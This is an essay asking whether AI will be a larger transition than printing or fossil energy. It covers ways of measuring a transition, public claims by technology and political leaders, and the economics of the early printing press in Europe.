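# Whether AI will be a larger technological transition than the printing press and fossil energy

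## What is compared, and how the size of a technological transition is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people once thought needed a mind, such as writing prose, recognising faces or proving theorems. Writers on technology often rank it with the printing press and fossil energy. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Britain built its industry on coal and steam in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the modern oil industry dates from 1859. Historians associate both printing and fossil energy with a technological transition, a lasting change in how people live and produce that a technology and the institutions that grow around it make possible.

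The ranking often comes with a three-step scheme in which print harnessed information, fossil fuel harnessed energy, and AI is now harnessing intelligence. To harness a resource here means to make it cheap for people to use on a large scale. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a paper on AI and productivity, comes close to this scheme, crediting the press with an "information revolution" and stating that "AI is to human thought what the steam engine was to human muscle". The technology writer Kevin Kelly described the last two steps in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post. He said that steam and fossil fuels gave people "artificial power" in place of muscle, and that AI will bring a second Industrial Revolution.

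The scheme simplifies the history. People kept written records for thousands of years before Gutenberg, and they ran mills on wind and water long before they used coal. Printing and fossil energy mostly changed the cost and scale of what people were already doing.

The three things being compared also differ in kind. The printing press is a machine, fossil energy is a family of fuels along with the engines, mines and railways that came with them, and AI is a set of methods with many products. The economist Carlota Perez (2024) argues that AI is part of the computing and communications revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, not a separate revolution. If she is right, fossil energy should be compared with computing as a whole. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear evidence that any single technology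 has ever transformed society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies did that, perhaps in combination with other social factors. They add that AI may be unusual because one underlying method yields a whole cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. The choice of unit therefore affects the result, and comparing all of AI with the steam engine alone would favour AI from the start.

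### Three meanings of "larger"

The claim that AI will be a larger transition than fossil energy can mean that human life will change more, that it will change faster, or that the technology itself will cause more of the change. People who argue about the ranking often switch between these meanings, though the ranking can depend on which one is used.

How much a technology eventually changes is a separate question from how quickly it does so. A feature in the IMF's magazine (2025) argued that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but that on the historical record its full economic effect will take time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded work on AI risk, suggested that developments in AI over a few decades might more or less "lock in" an enormous change that people would feel only later. The industrial revolution may have been in that position by 1810,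 when living standards had changed little but its eventual effect was close to guaranteed. A technology can also spread very quickly and change rather little in the end.

The part of a change due to a technology is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the world without it, so the estimate depends on what we assume that world would have had instead. If Britain had lacked the steam engine but still had its coal, waterwheels and canals, the loss might have been modest for some decades. The loss would have been far greater with no coal or oil at all for two centuries. Gutenberg's own counterfactual effect would be small if another craftsman would soon have built a press, even if printing itself changed Europe profoundly.

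### How economists estimate a technology's contribution

Electricity, the steam engine and the computer are standard examples of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and leads to further inventions in those uses. Nuclear weapons don't qualify because they have few uses, although they altered relations between great powers. The definition that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt from the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues also requires many spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for the technology and are not reflected in its price. For example, when a factory owner buys an electric motor and changes the layout of the workshop, a rival can copy the layout without paying for the idea.

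To find out how much technology adds to an economy, economists usually begin with growth accounting, which splits growth into the parts due to labour, to capital and to everything else:

growth of output = (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + growth of total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined. Economists estimate its growth indirectly, by subtracting the contributions of added labour and capital from output growth. If output grows by 3 per cent and labour and capital together account for 1.9 percentage points, the remaining 1.1 points are productivity growth. That remainder includes better technology, but also better management and errors in the data. It also leaves out part of a new technology's effect, because some of the technology is built into machines, which economists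 count as capital. As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, general-purpose technologies tend to raise productivity noticeably only after people have made many complementary inventions. Economic historians who have applied this method to steam find a small contribution in its early decades.

For a single improvement there is a shortcut, the share-times-saving rule, which economists know as Hulten's theorem:

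gain in total factor productivity ≈ the activity's share of the economy × the proportional cost saving

Suppose, for example, that bookkeeping makes up 4 per cent of an economy and that a new machine cuts its cost by a quarter. The economy can then produce about 1 per cent more from the same inputs (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01). This is a one-off rise in output, not an extra 1 per cent every year. Even a machine that made bookkeeping free would raise output by only about 4 per cent by this reckoning.

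The rule is a first-order estimate, reliable for small changes but shaky for large ones, because the shares change. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives a model with two goods, food and string quartets. Productivity grows by 5 per cent a year in food and by 1 per cent in quartets. People want only so much food, so as it becomes cheaper they spend a growing share of their income on quartets. Measured growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it falls from 5 per cent towards 1 as quartets become a bottleneck. If people instead buy so much more of a good when its price falls that its share of spending grows, the rule gives too low a figure.

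The rule is weakest on things that do not exist yet. Nobody can spend money on them, so their share of spending is zero, and multiplying by that share gives zero. Copying books by hand can only have been a very small part of Europe's economy in 1450, so the rule would assign the press only a small effect, whatever readers later did with the books. An estimate for AI based on the rule likewise omits any new science or industries that AI makes possible, unless they are estimated separately.

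### Six measures over three thousand years

In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* as a personal project. He asked how much human well-being had changed in any period since 1000 BCE, rather than tracing one technology through the accounts. He listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him, then searched for measures with usable estimates going back that far and found six.

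| Measure | What it stands for | Muehlhauser's reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | It adds up the harm from hunger, disease, violence and accidents |
| Income (GDP) per head | Economic well-being | It tracks what people can buy, and it pays for health and schooling |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | Extra money does most for the poorest |
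| Energy capture per person per day | Power to get things done | Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy |
| War-making capacity | Technological power | Records of war are unusually good, and battle tests who is stronger |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Democracies tend to respond to citizens and protect their rights |

Energy capture is all the energy a society takes from its surroundings as food, fuel and materials. Muehlhauser took his energy capture figures and war-making scores from the historian Ian Morris, whose estimates cover only the leading regions of East and West at each date.

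All six lines are nearly flat for millennia and rise sharply soon after 1800. Before industrialisation, average world life expectancy stayed between about 25 and 30 years, a range of perhaps 5 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its highest pre-industrial level, more than seven times that range. World income per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Morris scores the West's war-making at 250 points in 2000 and gives every army before 1600 less than 0.2. Catastrophes hardly show on the lines. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of humanity, but life expectancy soon returned to roughly its old level. He concluded that no other transition in recorded history comes close to industrialisation in size. The most likely rival, the adoption of farming, happened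 before written records.

The income figures are less certain than they look. They come from the economist J. Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP* (1998), which had no measurements of world income before 1820 to draw on. In the data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, population grew faster in richer periods. De Long assumed that the same relation held earlier and inferred incomes from the slow growth of ancient populations. When Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014, he joked that with no data "we can make data up out of thin air". He also offered a check from skeletons, which show that men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today.

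De Long also multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods. He reckoned that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and he called the adjustment "somewhat arbitrary". With it, income per head rises from 195 to 6,539 between 1800 and 2000, or about 34-fold, while without it the rise is from 722 to 6,103, or about eightfold. Even an eightfold rise is far larger than any in the earlier series, and newer data support the timing. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre, in *The Maddison Project* (2024), reports new estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before industrialisation. They show some earlier growth, but the world economy as a whole accelerated only after 1820.

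The outcomes Muehlhauser could not measure matter as much for the ranking as those he could. He found no long-run data on happiness or on social well-being, meaning trust, friendship and community. People who now live in conditions like those of the pre-industrial poor report low satisfaction with their lives, which suggests that happiness rose too, but people also adapt to their circumstances, and Muehlhauser left the question open. He would have preferred to chart the share of people not enslaved rather than the share living in democracies, but after much reading he found the estimates too patchy. He also chose to leave out Morris's index of information technology, which he thought a poorer guide to human power than war-making, and education, which he treated as a means to other goods. The effects of printing would be most likely to show in those two measures, so its absence from the six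 charts is only weak evidence that it mattered little.

He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution produced the bend, but wrote that this was "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". Heron of Alexandria described a working steam engine in antiquity, and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing. The charts show the final change well and its speed roughly, but they do not separate the effects of coal and engines from those of sanitation, vaccines, schools or political reform.

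### What income per head leaves out

Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that ten dollars' worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. His wealth could not buy a drug that did not exist, and this is the core of the case against income as a measure of welfare. More of the same goods soon adds little to a life, while new goods can add a lot, and real GDP records them badly. In the model with food and string quartets, GDP eventually ends up higher if nobody ever invents the quartet, although people are worse off. Trammell and Jones therefore work from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. The newsletter Faster, Please! gives the arithmetic: if workers want $1,000 more a year to accept one extra death per 10,000 workers, they put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. That value can rise over time because life has become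 better or because an extra dollar has come to matter less. Interest rates help to separate the two, which gives a short formula:

growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the yearly figures are 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7 = 2.3 per cent, which multiplies lifetime well-being about sevenfold over the period. Another way of estimating the value of life gives a factor of five, and the usual calculation from consumption gives roughly a doubling.

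The result depends heavily on the assumed interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even on the main assumptions, it has fallen by 0.5 per cent a year since 1980, the period of the personal computer and the internet, so the method does not automatically count new technology as a gain. Trammell also points out, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, that people may have grown more afraid of death without enjoying life more, for instance because fewer of them believe in heaven. The objection to using income as the measure is more secure than the sevenfold figure, and other methods support it. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, valued a century of gains in American life expectancy at over $1.2 million per person, none of which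 appears in income per head.

### When AI would count as transformative

The usual name for AI on the scale of Muehlhauser's great bend is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the idea for its grant-making. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

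- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The rough definition concerns AI's effects on the world, which people may recognise only long afterwards. The detailed definition, the job test, concerns what a system can do and at what price, so an observer could apply it before the economy had changed much. Karnofsky thought that AI which met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but said that neither strictly implies the other. Neither definition requires the AI to have a humanlike mind or sets a pace for the transition.

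Many readers took the phrase to mean something smaller, so Open Philanthropy had to explain that it did not mean the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. Its reason was that the supposed second and third revolutions barely stand out on Muehlhauser's charts beside the change that followed the first.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included the smaller cases by using a scale with three levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that even a motivated group with the knowledge and resources to try could not undo it. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

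*Narrowly transformative* AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare; swarms of armed drones might do the same. *Transformative* AI affects most of the important parts of life and raises productivity across the economy, as electricity did. Their two candidates are software that people can operate through ordinary language and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from stored data instead of live trial and error. *Radically transformative* AI changes basic measures of human welfare as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They expect this to require systems that can do most economically relevant tasks. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their radically transformative level, not their transformative one.

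A technology need not pass through the levels of the scale in order. Steam power began as a single critical technology and helped to start a radical transformation, whereas nuclear weapons changed warfare but led to nothing broader, at least directly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone could not explain why steam power led to a much larger transformation than electricity did. They also allow that AI might reach the top level without visibly passing through the lower ones, in which case modest early effects would be a poor guide to its eventual impact.

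## Who says AI outranks print, steam or oil, and why they say it

Most people who publicly rank AI against earlier technologies use an analogy rather than any of these measures. The analogy may be about the scale of a change, its speed, the range of activities it affects or the authorities it disrupts. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) object in *AI is (not) the new* that speakers seldom make clear which property they are comparing.

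### Statements from 2006 to 2026

The best-known early slogan, "data is the new oil", was about data rather than AI. Clive Humby, a British mathematician whose firm analysed shoppers' records for the supermarket Tesco, said it in 2006. He originally meant that data, like crude oil, is worth little until someone refines it. He did not claim that data would change the world as much as oil had, though people who repeat the slogan often use it to mean that.

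Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, called AI "the new electricity" in a talk at Stanford on 25 January 2017, an example that Qadri and colleagues cite. He said he could hardly think of an industry that AI would leave unchanged. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further in 2018 and again in January 2020, calling AI more profound than fire or electricity. *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still featured the line in June 2026. Readers can't check the comparison with fire against Muehlhauser's charts, which start in 1000 BCE, long after people began using fire.

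The comparison with printing is usually about knowledge and who controls it. Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in February 2023 that generative AI would change human thinking more than anything since printing, partly because it gives answers without showing how it reached them. In Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called AI the biggest thing since Gutenberg's press. Taken literally, that puts AI above steam, oil and electricity but not above print.

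Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe ten times faster. At a company event in February 2026, Josh Achiam, chief futurist at OpenAI, was more modest about size, comparing AI to the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions, but said it was advancing faster.

Donald Trump made several versions of the claim in 2026. On 29 July, he said of AI that "it's bigger than anything ever was", according to IANS's *AI bigger than internet, US must maintain lead over China, says Trump* (2026). On 17 November, at a summit in the Philippines, he called it the greatest opportunity for economic growth since the Industrial Revolution, as the Egyptian newspaper Veto reported in *ترامب* (2026). That wording still ranks the Industrial Revolution first. Three days later, at a White House news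 conference, he ranked AI above it, saying that people say so and that he agreed with them, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал развитие ИИ в США масштабнее промышленной революции* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Compared with | Property | Measure offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Humby (on data) | Oil | Value once refined | None |
| 2017 | Ng | Electricity | Breadth | None |
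| 2018, 2020 | Pichai | Fire and electricity | Scale | None |
| 2023 | Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher | Printing | Disruption of authority over knowledge | None |
| 2024 | Wheeler | Printing | Spread of knowledge, disruption of authority | Book output for print, no equivalent for AI |
| 2025 | Hassabis | Industrial Revolution | Scale and speed | "Ten times", without a unit |
| February 2026 | Achiam | Agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions | Breadth and speed | None |
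| 20 November 2026 | Trump | Industrial Revolution | Scale | None |

Hassabis was speaking to a journalist and probably meant nothing exact, but the meaning of his figure depends heavily on the unit, which he didn't give. De Long's lower estimate for the rise in world income per head since 1800 is eightfold, or 700 per cent. Ten times that increase would make people about 71 times as rich as at the start. But an eightfold rise is also three doublings, and ten times as many doublings would make people about a billion times as rich.

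The meaning of "ten times faster" is just as unclear. If it means that AI brings ten times as much change in 20 years instead of 200, the pace is a hundred times that of industrialisation. If it means that the pace itself is ten times as high, a change ten times as large still takes 200 years.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". If he is right, GDP could shrink even during the largest transition in history, so income might not reflect the change.

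If AI belongs to the computer revolution, as Perez holds, then Trump's earlier comparison, "bigger than the internet," ranks AI against another part of the same transition.

### How the comparison with industry came back

Simos, Konstantis and colleagues (2022), in *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power*, examined about a hundred articles on computers and automation, published from the early 1960s to 2020 in three science magazines, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Until the 1980s, most commentators assumed that computers would end the industrial age rather than start a new Industrial Revolution. One writer in *Nature* in 1963 looked forward to automatic factories and a 15-hour working week, but thought them possible only under socialism.

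The leading name for this future was the "post-industrial society", a term associated with the sociologist Daniel Bell. In 1976 Bell wrote that what counts in such a society is information, not "raw muscle power, or energy". He therefore put energy before information, while the sequence from print to fossil fuel to AI puts information first. Each sequence depends on which information technology its author picks as the start, and Bell was thinking of computers and office work rather than the printing press.

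Confidence in the post-industrial future faded in the 1980s, as critics pointed out that wealth still depended on control of production. By the 2010s many writers were describing AI as the engine of a "fourth industrial revolution". The history by Simos and colleagues takes the line about steam in its title from a 2018 article in *Science* about careers in AI. According to the article, steam power had helped people with manual labour, and AI would help them with intellectual labour.

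The idea is much older, and a survey of five English-language publications that starts in the 1960s would miss its origins. In *Cybernetics* (1948), several years before the phrase "artificial intelligence" came into use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the modern one was bound to devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Simos and colleagues trace the habit of calling machines intelligent back further, to the age of steam, when admirers described slide rules and calculating machines this way and dismissed the people who worked with them as unskilled attendants.

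Wiener meant his comparison as a warning, but writers in the articles from the 2010s mostly used the industrial precedent to calm fears about jobs, since earlier machines had destroyed old occupations and new ones had followed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2014 that most people now have jobs nobody had invented a century earlier, and that the same would be true in another century. Altman has made a similar argument. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* quotes him telling *The Indian Express* that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong". Writers in a minority of the articles disagreed, and one quoted the former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, who no longer believed that automation would always create jobs.

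This reassurance is in tension with the claim that AI outranks industrialisation. Past employment is a guide to the future only so far as AI resembles earlier machines. Someone who expects a change ten times larger and faster has less reason to rely on it, because workers would have far less time to move into new occupations, and AI might be able to do the new jobs too. A speaker can hold both views, but needs a further argument to reconcile them.

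### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the speakers in the table had a commercial or political interest in the comparison. Humby's business was data analysis. Ng was running AI research for Baidu and later founded AI companies, Pichai and Hassabis lead businesses that sell AI, and Achiam works for another. Schmidt invests in AI firms. An AI company has to pay for chips and data centres long before it knows what customers will spend, so it helps if investors expect a market on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Simos and colleagues cite the economist Robert Shiller's view that popular narratives can amplify booms and recessions and influence public policy. It is hard to tell how much money AI companies have raised because of this narrative, since investors also look at revenue and what the systems can do.

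Politicians can use the size of AI's expected gains to justify haste and light regulation. Trump made his July remark when asked about stronger rules for AI. He said his administration was looking at controls but did not want restrictions that would put the country second to China, and added that whoever wins with AI "is going to win". In September he said AI would be bigger than the internet and called warnings of doom a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet* (2026). At the November news conference he also defended data centres and threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build them abroad, according to Rosenberg's *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference* (2026).

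Others start from an equally large claim and ask for more government. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, called for rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics saw the proposals as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

Wheeler wants new expert agencies. He argues that Gutenberg's design was easy to copy and soon spread beyond anyone's control, and that AI is following the same path, with over 8,000 open-source generative models on one software platform by 2024. He concludes that governments should regulate what AI does, such as fraud or discrimination, instead of the technology itself. The parallel holds for small models that anyone can download, but it is weaker for the largest ones. Only a few companies can afford to train those,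 so a government could supervise them more directly than a pope could supervise Europe's printers.

Wheeler's incentives were mixed. He had a book on the subject to promote, and Brookings, the think tank that published him, discloses that Google is an unrestricted donor but says donations do not influence its findings. Yet he was arguing for closer oversight of companies like Google.

Some people who make the comparison have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has since used his freedom mainly to warn about AI. On the day he won a Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said that AI would be comparable with the Industrial Revolution, but would exceed people in intellectual ability instead of physical strength. In May 2025 the new pope, Leo XIV, spoke of "another industrial revolution" when he explained his choice of name, which recalls Leo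 XIII's defence of workers in the nineteenth century. Neither man put AI above the Industrial Revolution or offered a way to measure the two, but the comparison is hard to dismiss as salesmanship when they make it.

### Renaissance or Industrial Revolution

In the autumn of 2026, the choice of analogy became a policy dispute. Altman told the United Nations on 23 September that AI could bring either a "new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" or an Industrial Revolution of "upheaval and disarray". He had used the Industrial Revolution to reassure workers in his interview with *The Indian Express*, but now presented it as an outcome to avoid. He closed by calling for international cooperation and standards.

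Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a US group that promotes new technologies, replied on 9 October in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* (Koopman, 2026). He argued that Altman had the history backwards. The Renaissance produced great art for rich patrons and did little for anyone else. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. The Industrial Revolution began the greatest improvement in material life on record. Around 1800 about one English child in three died before the age of five, and today about one in 200 does. Koopman attributed the difference to power, which patrons held during the Renaissance and ordinary inventors gained during the Industrial Revolution. He fears that the rules Altman and other AI executives favour would bring patronage back by protecting existing companies and enlarging bureaucracies.

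The two men were partly describing different periods. "Upheaval" is a fair word for the early decades, before living standards had risen much, while Koopman's figures cover more than two centuries. Like Muehlhauser's charts, those figures also reflect medicine and sanitation, much of which governments paid for or required. Koopman also dates the shift in power too early, since most British working men could not vote until late in the nineteenth century.

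The Renaissance is an equally unclear comparison. It overlapped with the first 150 years of printing, which Koopman leaves out. Wheeler credits printing in that period with opening up inquiry and helping to produce the Reformation and the scientific method. Hassabis has used both analogies. Fortune reported that he expects AI to bring a "kind of new renaissance", but only after a shakeout lasting about ten years.

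Koopman's practical worry is that international standards would entrench OpenAI. Whether they would depends on what they require, what compliance costs a small company and who enforces them, not on builders' wages in 1600. Altman likewise has to base his case for standards on particular dangers that they would reduce.

Writers also compare AI with other precedents. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, discusses a book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind. Harding concludes from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet that democratic publics can steer a new technology. The essay calls these choices odd, partly because private interests now drive space exploration. It suggests that weapons of mass destruction are a better example of control, and water and electricity networks of benefits that reached most people.

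## The printing press in Europe, 1450 to 1600

Kissinger and Wheeler compared AI with printing because of the press's effect on knowledge, which began with a fall in the cost of copying books. Clark (2006) calculates in *A Farewell to Alms* that a scribe doing plain work, at about 3,000 words a day, took about 37 days to copy a 250-page book. Each additional copy took just as long. Handwriting also took up about twice as much space per word as print, which raised the cost of materials and binding.

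With movable type, most of the work on the text went into preparing the first copy. A craftsman cast large numbers of metal letters, and a compositor arranged them into pages. Pressmen inked each page and pressed sheet after sheet of paper onto it. When they had printed enough, the compositor took the page apart and reused the letters for another. Making the type was the most difficult step. Gutenberg needed a hard alloy that kept its shape as it cooled. Printers kept the right mixture of lead, tin and antimony more or less secret until a 1540 manual described how to cast type. According to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011), a full set of equipment cost anyone who could not make type as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years.

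Records from the Ripoli press in Florence show that in 1483 it spent three florins on setting each 20 pages of Plato's dialogues, while a good scribe charged one florin to copy 20 pages (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017, *New Media and Market Structure*). The press therefore matched the scribe on this cost after three copies, and it printed about a thousand. Our World in Data concludes that the cost per book fell by a factor of 341, but that is too high for a finished book, because typesetting was only one of the costs and paper remained expensive.

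The real price of books fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Printers changed their methods little over the next three centuries, and prices fell much more slowly. In 1500, Dutch books cost about a third of their pre-Gutenberg price, and in 1800 they cost about a sixth.

Book production rose as prices fell. In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimated that Western European printers produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts scribes had produced in the fourteenth century. Output had also grown before Gutenberg. In 900 it was 161 years ahead of its previous trend, and in 1200 it was 134 years ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*.

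In History Unplugged Podcast's *Why the Information Revolution Would Happened in Europe*, the historian Paul Dover argues that Europe would have had an information revolution without the press, because people were already writing far more by hand on newly affordable paper. This is plausible for letters, ledgers and government records, which did not need many copies, but less so for textbooks and pamphlets. Europe could more easily have done without Gutenberg than without printing, since others in Avignon and Haarlem were trying to develop a printing method at about the same time.

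### Identical copies and reliable texts

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is the best-known account of how cheap copies changed intellectual life. It expanded on speculations that she had called "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky" in an early article. Wide circulation let scholars keep many books in one room instead of travelling to find them, and notice where the authorities contradicted each other. Readers of an edition shared a standard text, so astronomers in Kraków and Paris could discuss the same diagram on the same page.

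Eisenstein particularly emphasized fixity, print's ability to preserve a text unchanged. Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a book, so a text usually got worse as it spread. A printed edition gave scholars a fixed version to correct, and the next edition could include their corrections, so knowledge could accumulate. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who published his atlas in 1570, asked readers to send him better information and used it in later editions.

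Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press alone did not make texts reliable. Printers often corrected errors partway through a run and still sold the uncorrected sheets, so copies of one edition could differ. Rivals reprinted popular works without permission and added new mistakes. In 1631 the king's printers in London left "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the press reproduced the error along with the rest of the text.

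Johns argues that readers came to trust print because people worked to make it trustworthy. Authors supervised their printers, booksellers guarded their reputations, and governments granted privileges and licences. In 1524 Martin Luther began marking authorised editions with his own emblem because so many faulty reprints were on sale. *The Nature of the Book* is mainly about seventeenth-century England, but the course slides *The Coming of Print, the Industrial Revolution of the Book, and Periodicals* (2017) quote Johns's broader point that print "could not simply transcend locale altogether".

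Eisenstein and Johns disagree more about what caused the changes than about what happened. Cumulative correction needed many near-identical copies, which scribes could not produce affordably. It also needed editors, honest publishers and readers who wrote in with corrections. If Johns is right, the press alone deserves less credit for early modern science than Eisenstein gave it, though it may still have been indispensable.

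### Why printing hardly shows in national income

The textbook chapter *Printing* (Revolutions in Communication, 2015) gives the press a central role in the Renaissance, the Reformation, the Enlightenment and the scientific and industrial revolutions. But in a 2001 paper, Clark called the press's effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small".

His reason is that people spent little on books. In the first decade of the sixteenth century, England produced about 20,000 volumes a year, worth about 0.02 per cent of national income. By the 1550s it produced 100,000 a year, but because prices had fallen, these were worth only 0.11 per cent. Under the share-times-saving rule, a two-thirds saving on 0.11 per cent of national income is a one-time gain of about 0.07 per cent.

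The rule is unreliable for a price change this large, but we can set an upper limit on what buyers saved. If English buyers in the 1550s had paid the pre-Gutenberg price, three times as much, for all 100,000 volumes, they would have spent an extra 0.22 per cent of national income. They would have bought far fewer books at that price, so their actual saving was smaller.

Clark's own productivity series, a craftsman's wage divided by the price of a standard book, implies a bigger improvement. It grows by 2.6 per cent a year from the 1450s to the 1550s, or about thirteenfold over the century. Using that figure raises the upper limit to about 1.3 per cent of income, still a small gain for a hundred years. Productivity in English cotton manufacture grew at a similar rate, 2.4 per cent a year, from the 1760s to the 1860s, but cotton made up about 6 per cent of the economy, so the improvement visibly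 raised national output. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, similarly argues that innovation before 1750 was too weak to raise growth much, although the press did put copyists out of work.

Clark also notes that this measure gives most weight to improvements in food, clothing and shelter, because most people in 1550 spent their money on those. He therefore estimated how living standards would have changed for priests, doctors and lawyers if they had shared modern tastes, including a taste for reading. By the middle of the seventeenth century, their real wage would have been nearly 2.5 times its level around 1300, while a farm worker's had risen by only a third. The calculation covers many goods besides books, and Clark had to assume that professional pay rose in line with farm wages. Still, it suggests how scholars could have experienced a revolution that farm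 workers hardly noticed.

None of these sums includes spillovers, such as the bookkeeping methods that a merchant's partners and apprentices picked up from his manual for nothing.

### Evidence from cities

Dittmar looked for these spillovers in the growth of cities. Hardly any income figures exist for individual cities in this period, so he used population, which historians generally treat as a sign of prosperity. His main source covers 2,204 European cities that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some point between 1000 and 1800. Printers had set up in 205 cities by 1500. He compared the growth of these cities with that of cities without a press, allowing for differences in size, country, access to water, universities, political status and the security of property.

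The cities that gained a press did not grow significantly faster than the others between 1400 and 1500, but they did over the next century. Dittmar's headline result is that they grew 60 per cent faster than otherwise similar cities, though his estimates vary considerably with the method. The table converts these estimates from logarithms into the extra population that a city with an early press had by 1600.

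| Comparison | Cities | Extra population by 1600 | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cities with and without a press | 495 | 21% | Yes |
| Only cities with complete records from 1300 to 1800 | 202 | 40% | Yes |
| Using distance from Mainz | 410 | 78% | Yes, but only just |
| Ports with complete records | 45 | About 300% | Yes |
| Inland cities with complete records | 157 | 11% | No |

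The difficulty with a direct comparison is that printers went looking for towns with money and readers, and may have picked places that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar therefore looked for something that affected a town's chance of getting a press but not its prospects. He chose distance from Mainz. In the early decades, almost everyone who could cast type had learned the craft from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. These men moved outwards from Mainz, so nearby towns were more likely to get a press. If distance affected growth only through printing, then:

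effect of a press on growth = effect of distance on growth ÷ effect of distance on the chance of a press

A town about 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was 6 percentage points less likely to have an early press, and its population growth was 0.03 lower on the logarithmic scale. Dividing the second difference by the first, before rounding, gives an estimated effect of 0.58 for an early press, which corresponds to 78 per cent more inhabitants.

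This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent margin of error that runs from almost no effect to more than a tripling. The method also requires that distance from Mainz made no difference to growth before printing. Dittmar found no statistically significant link between the two from 1400 to 1500, but the estimated effect for that century was 0.05, which is larger than the 0.03 he found afterwards, though less certain. Towns near Mainz may therefore already have been growing faster. When he allowed for differences between countries in an earlier version, the estimated link was in the opposite direction, and again not significant.

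He also repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. Those estimates range from −14 to +2, which is too erratic to add much evidence. The figure of about 20 per cent is safer, provided the comparison controls for whatever attracted printers.

The growth advantage of cities with early presses was concentrated in ports. Dittmar estimates that a port with an early press ended the century about four times as large as it would otherwise have been, though only 16 ports in the sample had one. Printers had set up in 36 per cent of ports and 43 per cent of other cities, so they were not simply choosing ports.

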